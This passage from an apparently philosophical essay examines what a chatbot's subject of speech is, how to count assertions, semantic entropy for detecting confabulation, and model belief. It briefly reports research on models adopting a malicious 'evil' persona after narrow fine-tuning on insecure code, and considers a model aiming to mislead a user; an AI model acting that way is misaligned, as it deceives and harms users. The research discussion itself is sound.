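Some services also change the model mid-conversation, for example by switching between a standard model and one that generates reasoning before it answers. Suppose the conversation in A continues, and the software passes the user's next message, "Are you sure?", to version 2, which outputs "No, Elbrus is higher." If the user was talking to a virtual instance of version 1, he is now talking to a different interlocutor.

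Chalmers thinks the interlocutor survives the change. He identifies it with a thread, which is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history as its context (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). In the extended conversation, a single thread said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe and then denied it. A, C and E still have three different subjects, because no history passes between their conversations.

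The thread meets the persistence requirement, which the virtual instance fails when the model changes. Chalmers also sympathises with psychological accounts of personal identity, on which links such as memory make someone the same person over time. The conversation history works rather like a memory. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have one personality at work and another at home. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online essay, repeats his argument that something spread over many machines can still be real. An Amazon shopping cart, for example, depends on computers around the world, but we treat it as one cart.

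Congdon doubts that threads have natural boundaries. A program could switch between two models after every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. Speech reports would then make no sense, because A is several tokens long and nothing would have said all of it. Chalmers's definition can also cover this case, since it doesn't require successive instances to run the same model.

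### Is the interlocutor an illusion?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no interlocutor lasts through a conversation, and he calls the impression that one does the "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that a conversation with ten exchanges might involve ten implementations of a model in ten data centres, connected only by a text record. Birch thinks the record is not enough to make them one persisting individual on any reasonable theory of personal identity. He compares the situation to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time, and even detailed notes do not make the next doctor the same person as the last.

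Birch accepts that each instance could rebuild beliefs and desires from the record. But he expects the rebuilt ones to differ substantially from the earlier ones, because a model's internal states at one step do little to determine its states at the next.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because two doctors who read the same notes have different brains and different pasts, whereas two servers running version 1 have the same weights and receive the same text. Keeling and Street point out that if the second doctor exactly duplicated the first, memories included, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* adds that chance need not break the connection between steps. If someone assigns odds to several things she might do, uses a random device to choose one, and goes for a walk as a result, her walk still follows from the state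 of mind in which she set the odds.

These replies don't help if the models differ, so Keeling and Street also argue that Birch is wrong to look inside the models for what the user is talking to. They think the user is talking to a character that emerges from the conversation as user and model each form expectations about the other. Their argument relies on interpretationism and on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it gives a more efficient description of the data than listing every detail.

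They contrast such characters with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and both tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its personality, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that would show either of them to be wrong. But two users who guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check their guesses against its answer.

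This argument seems to prove too much, since it would also give minds to the characters in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, who are predictable too. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, Callum can predict what the Queen will do from what she wants. Keeling and Street answer that he can predict this at least as well from Roberta's wish to play the part, without supposing that the Queen has a mind. They think a chatbot's character has no such player behind it, because several models may contribute to the character and a model has no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces. The character can then survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives while a series of men take the name.

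Keeling and Street acknowledge that their case depends on interpretationism. It is also weaker for short exchanges. If the question in A opened the conversation, the user and version 1 had hardly begun to form expectations about each other. On their view, A and C have different characters as subjects, because a character exists only in the conversation that produces it. They doubt, however, that a pirate who exists only because a user typed "You are a pirate" needs a psychological explanation, and the same may be true of the Alpine guide in E. If the guide isn't a character with a mind, E needs another subject, perhaps the assistant that plays the guide.

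### What attention carries from token to token

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by examining how models process text. Language models contain attention heads, which let them draw on earlier parts of the text. For each token, a head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself, and the program stores both. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and brings in each value in proportion to how well its key matches. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where other parts of the network combine the two names and connect them with basketball. Attention then carries this result to the position of "plays", where the model predicts the next word.

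In Llama 3 70B, 8 heads in each of 80 layers link the prediction at the 101st token to each of the 100 earlier tokens. That makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of the activity inside a language model seems to carry plans. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. Attention carried the pattern forward, and it steered the choice of words towards the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that something besides the text record connects one step with the next.

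This also gives them an argument against the thread. A new model cannot use the old keys and values, because they work only with the weights that computed them. It has to process the whole conversation again and compute its own. If the model is replaced after "His hunger", the new model receives those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and it may continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin see this as the sudden replacement of whatever mental states the old model had. They conclude that such a conversation hosts two minds, one after the other, and so prefer the virtual instance.

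When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually has to recompute the keys and values, because storing and sending them takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. The same weights and text give almost exactly the same results, so the plan for "rabbit" returns, and we can regard the virtual instance as the same one after an interruption. Birch also worries about models that send different inputs to different sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin reply that every token in such a model still passes through the same attention layers.

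Their argument answers Birch well for conversations that stay with one model, but it's less convincing against the thread. It assumes representationalism, the view that a belief or intention requires an internal state with the right content and role. Keeling and Street could reply that the character continues as long as the new model can maintain it.

The lost plan also matters little for reports of speech, since nobody reports a rhyme that never appeared. In the extended conversation about Mont Blanc, version 2 receives the full text of A, and its "No" answers a question about that text. A reporter can write that the chatbot withdrew its answer, just as a company can withdraw a statement after replacing its spokeswoman. If the reporter writes that the chatbot changed its mind, it matters that its internal states were replaced.

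### Minds as personas

Beckmann and Butlin propose two alternatives to the virtual instance, both based on personas. They use "persona" to mean a stable character, with its own values and traits, that a model can adopt repeatedly. The helpful assistant is the standard example. Another is an "evil" persona, which some models adopt after further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. These models then give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

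Much of the evidence they cite comes from a study by Lu and colleagues of the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer questions in 275 roles, including analyst, ghost and bohemian. They averaged the model's internal activity over its answers in each role, which gave them 275 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then looked for the directions along which the points varied most. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the direction with the most variance ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. It therefore measures roughly how far a model has moved from its usual assistant role.

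A model's position along this direction affects what it outputs. In one conversation, a model gradually began to claim it was conscious as its position moved away from the assistant end. When the researchers limited how far the position could move, the claims stopped.

In a small follow-up experiment with Qwen, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and altered the keys and values stored at the model's own earlier tokens, pushing them towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without this change and a "language model" every time with it. This suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation partly because the model attends to its own earlier tokens.

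It is less clear that personas have boundaries. Roles can vary along a small number of dimensions without falling into separate groups. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the evidence for separate regions is partial, and the study of 275 roles covers only three fairly small models.

On Beckmann and Butlin's **instance-persona view**, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which a single persona is active. If a conversation drifts from the assistant to a character that claims to be conscious, one mind replaces another. One objection is based on the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his skull. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally think of him as the same man. A model also keeps access to the earlier conversation after its persona changes, so the new mind would begin its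 existence already connected to another's mental life. Beckmann and Butlin concede that this is a real drawback of the view.

On their **model-persona view**, a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces behaviour when a given persona is active, and the same mind can span many conversations. Suppose a user grows attached to a character, loses his account, and later gets the same model to take on that character again. The view explains why it is natural to think he has to some extent found the character again, although nothing it learned in the old conversation carries over to the new one.

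The answers in A and C presumably both come from the assistant, so they have two subjects on the instance-persona view but only one on the model-persona view. The guide in E is probably a role rather than a persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from the shallower roles that a model plays on top of them, such as Charles Darwin. They note that an assistant merely playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. If the guide is such a role, the assistant is the subject of E too, and A, C and E together have three subjects on the instance-persona view and one on the model-persona view.

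On the model-persona view, the user's complaint is therefore true of a single mind, again apart from "then". Beckmann and Butlin accept that such a mind can hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations, and compare it to a person whose beliefs change over time because of different experiences. The comparison works well if one user tells the chatbot about an event and another tells it something incompatible. It fits A and C less well, since neither user provided evidence about the heights of the mountains, and the differences in language and wording between their questions are not reasons to change a belief about those heights.

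### What "I" refers to

Asking what a chatbot's "I" refers to doesn't identify the subject, because "I" refers to the speaker and we would already need to know what the speaker is. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists several things the word could refer to: the underlying model, the running process that serves many users at once, the instance serving one user, or the model together with the saved state of one conversation. He argues that we don't have to choose one for every case. Context can favour a wider or a narrower reference, and sometimes we should accept the ambiguity.

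In one of Shanahan's examples, a user points out a mistake and the chatbot outputs, "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve." Any improvement would come from later training, too late to affect this conversation, so Shanahan infers that "I" refers to something beyond it. In another example, a user says that the chatbot claimed a few minutes ago to feel happiness like a human, but the user is thinking of a conversation in another window. The chatbot might reasonably deny having said so. In that case, Shanahan concludes, "I" must refer to something confined to the present conversation, if it coherently refers to anything.

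Both arguments rely on choosing a reference that makes the output true or reasonable, but many outputs are neither. Version 1's outdated statement that it is "now" the latest model is false, and "I am still learning" could be false too. In the other example, the user's "you" seems to refer to something that spans both windows. If the chatbot's "I" refers only to the present conversation, its denial doesn't contradict the user, because they are talking about different things.

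A modest version of the proposal is still plausible. "Here" can refer to a room or to a whole country, and the conversation usually shows which. Similarly, "I" could always refer to the speaker while the conversation shows how much to count as the speaker. Role play complicates this. If the guide in E says "I was born in Chamonix", "I" refers to the guide within the performance, so a reporter should not write that version 1 said that version 1 was born in Chamonix.

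### Does the reporter's purpose choose the subject?

The subject of a report can vary in much the same way. Beckmann and Butlin mention a related proposal by Jones and colleagues that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts. We already do something similar with newspapers. If a newspaper's London edition praises a play and its Edinburgh edition condemns it, the director can complain that the newspaper contradicted itself, and the London editor can truthfully reply that her edition didn't.

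Someone deciding whether to use version 1 for geography homework has good reason to treat the model as the subject. She will start new conversations with it, so she should count both A and C when she judges its reliability. A user checking whether his own conversation is consistent should treat the thread as the subject, including any part that version 2 produced. The virtual instance is the more useful subject for checking whether a plan persisted after a change of model.

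But once a reporter has chosen a subject, the truth of the report no longer depends on her purpose. The user's complaint uses one grammatical subject for both "said" and "denied", so it is true only if the same thing did both. If "Europe" has the same borders in A and C, version 1 did both, but neither the thread in A nor the thread in C did. A clearer report would be "In separate conversations, version 1 said in English that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe and denied it in Italian." This names the subject and doesn't suggest that anything changed its mind.

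Letting the subject vary resolves most of the dispute about reports of speech. In its weak sense, "said" requires only words that express the proposition in context. So the model and the thread can both be subjects of A, just as we can attribute a review to both a newspaper and its London edition.

A reporter may have good reasons to ask about the model instead of the thread, but those reasons cannot give the model a belief, so the dispute over which candidate has the belief mostly remains. Chalmers requires coherence, Keeling and Street look for patterns that improve prediction, and Beckmann and Butlin look for internal states that persist. Each test may favour a different candidate. If separate conversations form their own views about Mont Blanc and the model as a whole has none, "Version 1 believes that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe" is false, even if the reporter needs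 to know what version 1 believes.

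## When do answers to different prompts assert the same thing?

Version 1 asserted two things in A and B if we count acts, because it produced two utterances in two conversations. If we count contents, it asserted only one, that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe. We could also count kinds of act, such as asserting, guessing and acting a part. If the Alpine guide in E had spoken the same sentence as in A, the two outputs would have had the same content, but the guide's would have been a performance rather than an answer.

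Two answers are usually said to assert the same thing when their assertions have the same content. A and F answer the same question and mention the same mountain, but their contents differ because F puts Mont Blanc first only on a condition. The same problem arises when we ask whether two answers "said" the same thing, so it matters even if models cannot assert anything.

### Four ways to compare two answers

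Counting contents requires sorting answers into groups so that each answer belongs to exactly one. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, points out that this requires an equivalence relation, which has three properties. Every answer is equivalent to itself. If answer A is equivalent to answer B, then B is equivalent to A. If A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. This last property, transitivity, causes the most trouble.

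**Same sentence.** Identical wording is an equivalence relation, but Liu considers it too strict, since "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive" mean the same thing. This criterion would also separate A from B. In other cases it is too lax. "This one is higher" has different contents beside different photographs, and the content of a bare number in a multiple-choice test depends on the options. If a researcher lists Mont Blanc as option 1 and Elbrus as option 2, then swaps them, a model that outputs "1" both times has given two different answers.

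On the **same proposition** criterion, two answers assert the same thing when they express the same proposition. This handles all of these cases. "Yes" has no content apart from its question, but after the question in B it expresses the same proposition as A. However, the criterion doesn't include a test for whether two answers express the same proposition. Theories of propositions disagree about cases such as Cicero and Tully, and a researcher with a thousand answers needs a test she can apply.

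Under two-way entailment, two answers count as the same if each follows from the other. Liu states this as one being true if and only if the other is, which has to mean that they would be true in exactly the same possible situations. If it meant only that both are in fact true or both in fact false, all true answers would count as the same, and so would all false ones.

Even the stronger condition, that two answers be true in exactly the same possible situations, fails in mathematics. "There are infinitely many primes" and "Two is the only even prime" are both true in every possible situation, so the condition counts them, and all other theorems, as the same answer. It also counts "17 + 25 = 41" and "17 + 25 = 43" as the same answer, because neither is true in any possible situation, even though they are different mistakes.

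Entailment also depends on what we assume. If the Caucasus is outside Europe, A and F entail each other, because F then means that Mont Blanc is the highest. If the Caucasus is in Europe, A and F contradict each other. Without an assumption about the border, neither entails the other. A person or program that assumes the Caucasus is outside Europe may therefore group A with F, and the added premise may go unnoticed.

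If samesaying is whatever relation makes speech reports true, it cannot sort answers into groups, because true reports can leave things out. In Davies's example, Kadi says that she did not fail any students, and we can report that she said that Alice passed, and also that she said that Bea passed. If we grouped two utterances whenever one could serve as a report of the other, Kadi's remark would belong with both "Alice passed" and "Bea passed", which don't belong together. The relation also runs in only one direction, since someone who says only that Alice passed has not said that no student failed. Davidson avoids both problems by requiring exactly the same import, but that again leaves us without a test.

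In principle, two answers seem to assert the same thing when they express the same proposition in context. For ordinary factual questions, a reasonable test is whether each answer entails the other, as long as we read each answer together with its question and state any assumption we rely on. This test needs some further restriction before it is used for mathematics.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known automatic test for when a chatbot is making things up. It builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. The test is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, a model asked the same question several times may sometimes name the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but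 wrong one.

Their method has three steps. First, they sample several answers, usually ten, to one question. Next, a program goes through the answers in order and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. Finally, the program computes the entropy over the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

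SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace them. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 nats if all ten answers are in one group and about 2.30 nats if each is in its own group.

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment and gave it the question along with the two answers, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about the capital of France. This also lets the method group B with A, provided that GPT-3.5 is given the user's question in B.

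They tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. A score of 1 would mean every wrong answer had higher entropy than every right one, and guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy computed over word sequences without grouping them by meaning. The models are now old, but the result shows that grouping answers by meaning, even imperfectly, gave information about which were wrong that wording alone did not.

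Longer answers are harder to compare because they contain many claims and may agree on only some of them. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and collected three new answers to each question. They then grouped these answers with the original claim. The questions determine what counts as agreement. If a biography gives the year and town of someone's birth, answers to a question about the year won't reveal a disagreement about the town.

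### Ten answers about one mountain

Suppose we put the question from A to version 1 ten times. Six answers are "Mont Blanc", three are "Elbrus", and one is "Mont Blanc, 4,806 metres". The last answer entails that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, but the short answer does not entail anything about metres. Two-way entailment therefore gives three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

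−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

If we count the longer answer as also saying "Mont Blanc", there are two groups:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats.

An entropy of 0.90 is equivalent to about 2.5 equally common answers, and 0.61 to about 1.8. The outputs are the same in both cases, so the drop of about a third in measured uncertainty comes from changing the rule for counting assertions.

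In a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of a British satellite television service. Some answers gave the date 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The study's program put them in separate groups and classed the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the difference probably didn't matter in that context and conclude that grouping requires judgment.

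Whether two answers have the same content is easily confused with whether they give the same answer to the question asked. "Mont Blanc, 4,806 metres" gives more information than "Mont Blanc", so their content differs, but both name the same mountain as the highest. Someone measuring how reliably version 1 names a mountain should use two groups, while someone checking how often it adds a height should use three. Readers of a published entropy need to know which grouping the researcher used.

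The judge's instructions can determine which answers count as the same assertion, even if nobody has explicitly decided that question. *VISTA* (2026), which compares the answers of models that process images, instructs the judge to ignore differences in "wording or detail level" and compare core claims. A judge following these instructions would probably put all seven Mont Blanc answers together. Farquhar and colleagues had the judge check only whether one answer entails the other, which favours sorting the Mont Blanc answers into three groups.

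Ignoring detail also threatens transitivity. Suppose there is an eleventh answer, "Mont Blanc, on the French border". It matches the plain "Mont Blanc" if we ignore detail, but a judge may well decide that it doesn't match "Mont Blanc, 4,806 metres", because each contains a fact that the other lacks. If the plain answer comes first, both longer answers join its group. If one of the longer answers comes first, the other may end up in a group of its own. The number of groups then depends on the order in which the program processes the answers. According to Liu, the method's inventors acknowledged this weakness in 2023.

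Researchers have tried to remove this dependence. *VISTA* compares every pair of answers and groups those connected by a chain of matches, so two answers that don't match can still end up in the same group. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a group if it matches at least one member, then runs a second program to split the larger groups. Liu treats each match as a random event and looks for the grouping that best fits all of them, so single errors matter less. This helps if the judge errs at random, but not if its criterion for "the same" is itself not transitive.

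### How often does the grouping go wrong?

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that grouping answers with different meanings makes the entropy too low, while putting paraphrases in separate groups makes it too high. Published error rates differ a good deal, partly because researchers count different things.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between automatic methods and a person in grouping answers by meaning. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with more than one right answer, like "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of them after a human check. A human annotator grouped 100 answers by GPT-4o-mini to each question. The researchers then checked, for every pair of answers, whether an automatic method and the annotator agreed on whether the two belonged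 together. Where the answers had several meanings, a language model acting as judge agreed with the annotator on 84 per cent of pairs, and a smaller program trained to detect entailment agreed on 85 per cent. Where all the answers meant the same, the figures were 80 and 89 per cent. Every error here separated two answers with the same meaning, so the methods found some uncertainty where there was none.

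Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that an entailment program had put together and found that 8 per cent were clearly wrong. This doesn't count pairs that the program wrongly kept apart.
- *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits by Lamb and colleagues in which grouping by a language model was about 94 per cent accurate on short factual questions. Most of the errors came from splitting up wordy refusals to answer.
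- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had a model score how far the answers in lists of five agreed. Its score matched the one that two human experts settled on in 66 per cent of lists, and was within one point in 91 per cent.

Adding more judges may not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the judgements of 32 language models with human labels on two standard collections of sentence pairs for testing entailment. Individual models agreed with the labels on 60 to 72 per cent of pairs in one collection and 71 to 85 per cent in the other. A majority vote beat the best single model only in the second collection. In the first, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on the same 38 pairs, far more than independent errors would produce. These pairs are not short answers to a shared question, so the rates may not carry over to such answers,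 but the problem of shared errors probably does.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the main weakness of semantic uncertainty quantification is how it compares answers, and that researchers have spent too much effort on better formulas for the last step. They tested standard comparison programs on pairs of answers for which the correct judgment was clear. Entailment programs gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. Programs that compare sentences by general similarity of meaning made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the one fact that mattered, because the other words were the same.

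Hoche and colleagues then trained a program to compare answers taking the question into account. Replacing the usual programs with this one improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons and raised semantic entropy's score from 0.61 to 0.73. When they retrained the program without the question, their best method did slightly worse in all 18 combinations of model and test set. This is modest evidence for the philosophical point about B, that an answer's content depends partly on its question.

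Their training data, however, are based on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This conveniently groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", and would also group "Mont Blanc, 4,806 metres" with "Mont Blanc". But the assumption is false for questions like those McCabe and colleagues used, since "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct answers to "Name a continent on Earth". The program has therefore learned a rule for counting assertions that suits questions with one right answer. The rule improves error detection, but this does not show that it can tell in general whether two answers have the same content.

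Grouping answers by meaning doesn't always improve detection. When *Anchor and Check* used entailment instead of a simple comparison of wording on two sets of trivia questions, every method that relied on agreement between answers did 1.1 to 2.6 points worse. Short answers such as names leave little room for paraphrase, so the entailment program had few chances to help and could still make mistakes. The scores also deserve some caution, because *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers who evaluate measures of uncertainty rarely check their automated judges of correctness against human judgments.

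### Does rewording the question change the answer?

The answers discussed so far were to the same question and differed only by chance. People who call a chatbot inconsistent often mean that it answers differently when they reword the question. To confirm this, a researcher has to show that the content of the answer changed, that both wordings ask the same thing, and that the change was not due to chance.

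Chance alone can often make answers differ. If version 1 names Mont Blanc 70 per cent of the time and Elbrus 30 per cent, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. A researcher who asked once in each of two wordings would see a change in 42 per cent of trials even if the wording had no effect. If answers with and without the height were grouped separately, as in the ten answers, the figure would be 54 per cent. The researcher therefore needs to repeat each wording several times, or at least measure how often identical prompts give different answers.

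*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked unusually carefully whether its questions were equivalent. It tests models on dilemmas in which they can put the protection of one subject first. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently checked whether each new version kept the same meaning and constraints but used different wording. They rejected 23. The researchers gave the remaining 262 to four models and found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the subject first.

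An unchanged rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same. If 20 answers change in one direction and 20 in the other, the rate stays the same. The rate is enough for someone who wants to know how often a model makes a certain choice, but it is less useful to someone who wants to quote the model's answer to one dilemma.

An earlier experiment, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), found that rewording multiple-choice science questions changed some of two small models' answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, and the share of answers that changed must have been larger, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. These were changes of content, since the models had to choose between different options. But both models have only about seven billion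 parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

How strongly a model favours an answer also depends partly on how the answer is worded, even when the content is the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four larger models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, and scored answer options by their best paraphrase instead of only by the original wording. Doing this for the correct option alone raised scores by 5 to 9 points. The semantic entropy formula accounts for wording by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings in a group, whereas an ordinary multiple-choice test gives each option only one wording.

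Irrelevant additions and changes of order can also alter answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models were distracted by irrelevant text, used information less well when it was moved within the prompt, and scored very differently after format changes. Those studies established that the effects exist, but they measured the rates on models of that time, so the rates shouldn't be quoted for a current chatbot.

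*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models for the same number in three wordings and also has them compare two things, asking sometimes for the larger and sometimes for the smaller. This design would work well for the Mont Blanc case. We could ask version 1 for the heights of Mont Blanc and Elbrus, then which is higher, and then which is lower. If it answered "Elbrus" to both comparisons, its answers would contradict each other even though they were worded identically.

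### One answer, the most frequent answer or all of them?

One answer is enough to support a past-tense report of what a model said. If version 1 answered "Elbrus" in one of ten conversations, it is true that it said in that conversation that Elbrus is the highest mountain in Europe. The report should identify the conversation, because otherwise readers will assume that they would get the same answer. But the English present tense in "Version 1 says that Elbrus is the highest" usually describes a habit, as in "My doctor says that I should walk more", and a single answer is poor evidence of a habit.

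The most frequent answer seems better suited to that claim, but it can depend on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the ten answers had been four of "Elbrus", three of "Mont Blanc" and three of "Mont Blanc, 4,806 metres". The most frequent answer is Elbrus if the two forms of the Mont Blanc answer are counted separately, but Mont Blanc, by six to four, if they are counted together. If only the most frequent answer is reported, readers also can't tell a model that always names Mont Blanc from one that names it slightly more than half the time.

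Reporting the whole distribution of answers gives readers the most information. "Asked ten times, version 1 named Mont Blanc seven times and Elbrus three times" lets them judge how stable the answer is. Readers also need details such as the exact prompt and the temperature, which affects how uneven the split is. Ten answers are a small sample, though. A model that favoured neither mountain would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. Rare answers may not appear at all, so the usual calculation from ten answers tends to underestimate the entropy, as McCabe and colleagues found.

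Whether to use one answer or a distribution of answers depends on the claim. A journalist reporting a chatbot's damaging error needs only that answer and its context. A teacher deciding whether pupils can rely on a particular version of the chatbot needs the distribution of its answers, preferably over several wordings that pupils might use.

The distribution of version 1's answers is not something version 1 said. None of the ten answers mentions any doubt, so it would be wrong to report that version 1 said Mont Blanc is probably the highest, or that the answer depends on the border. Version 2 did say in F that it depends on the border, and if it said so in all ten conversations, the entropy would be zero. Entropy can therefore be low when the answers openly leave the question undecided, and high when each of the ten answers sounds certain.

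*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable "semantic belief". That conclusion applies to the split between Mont Blanc and Elbrus only if the answers are incompatible. If "Europe" includes the Caucasus in the three answers that name Elbrus and excludes it in the seven that name Mont Blanc, all ten are true, and the entropy measures variation in how the model uses the word "Europe".

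## What does a model believe if its answers change with the prompt?

Suppose we ask version 1 in ten conversations which mountain is the highest in Europe. It answers Mont Blanc in seven and Elbrus in three, and "Europe" covers the same territory each time, so the answers conflict. Version 1 might believe that the answer is Mont Blanc and sometimes misreport its belief. It might be about 70 per cent sure that it is Mont Blanc, or it might have no opinion. The answers fit all three explanations, and which one we should accept depends partly on what it takes to believe something.

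### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that have to be true for the actions to promote them. If a woman who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, we can infer that she thinks it may rain.

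A alone cannot show what version 1 believes, because the belief we infer from it depends on the goal we assume. If version 1 aims to inform the user, A makes sense only if it believes that Mont Blanc is the highest, but if it aims to mislead him, A fits the belief that Elbrus is. An interpreter needs many outputs to find the combination of goals and beliefs that best explains those outputs.

Some sceptics doubt that a chatbot does enough for anyone to interpret it as having beliefs, since it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who spent her whole life typing could still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, programs built on language models that write software. Such an agent can make a plan, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by what the agent believes is wrong with the code. However, the user sets the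 agent's goals, and the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models. If a small change in a question makes a chatbot behave quite differently, it is hard to find one set of goals and beliefs that explains both responses.

Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief has the same difficulty, since it also requires behaviour that we can interpret as belief. It postpones the question of whether the belief is real, and Congdon objects that we will have to answer it eventually. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to him to be one of degree. He has a point about ordinary reports, which use "believes" without mentioning quasi-belief.

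The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls his view superficialism, also puts little weight on internal mechanisms. He thinks that believing something means having enough of the dispositions people associate with believing it, such as saying it, relying on it in reasoning and being surprised if it turns out to be false. Juliet, one of his examples, has only some of these dispositions. She sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to people suggest that she thinks otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't, and that we should just describe her dispositions.

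The same could be true of version 1 if its answers divide seven to three. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for how many answers make a belief, but it does not explain why the answers vary, since chance, flattery and role play could all produce the same split.

### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that version 1 believes that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

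Researchers look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work for them. We can find out whether a person thinks Elbrus or Mont Blanc is higher by letting her choose between a bet that pays a dollar if Elbrus is higher and one that pays a dollar if Mont Blanc is. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want one.

Accuracy requires the state to mark most true sentences as true on subjects where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. Azaria and Mitchell trained a program to tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's internal activity, and it did well on sentences like "Penguins can fly." But none of their sentences contained a negation, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added ones like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent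 to between 40 and 60 per cent. The program had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

Coherence requires the state to respect logic and to treat sentences with the same meaning alike. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not be confident both that it does and that it doesn't.

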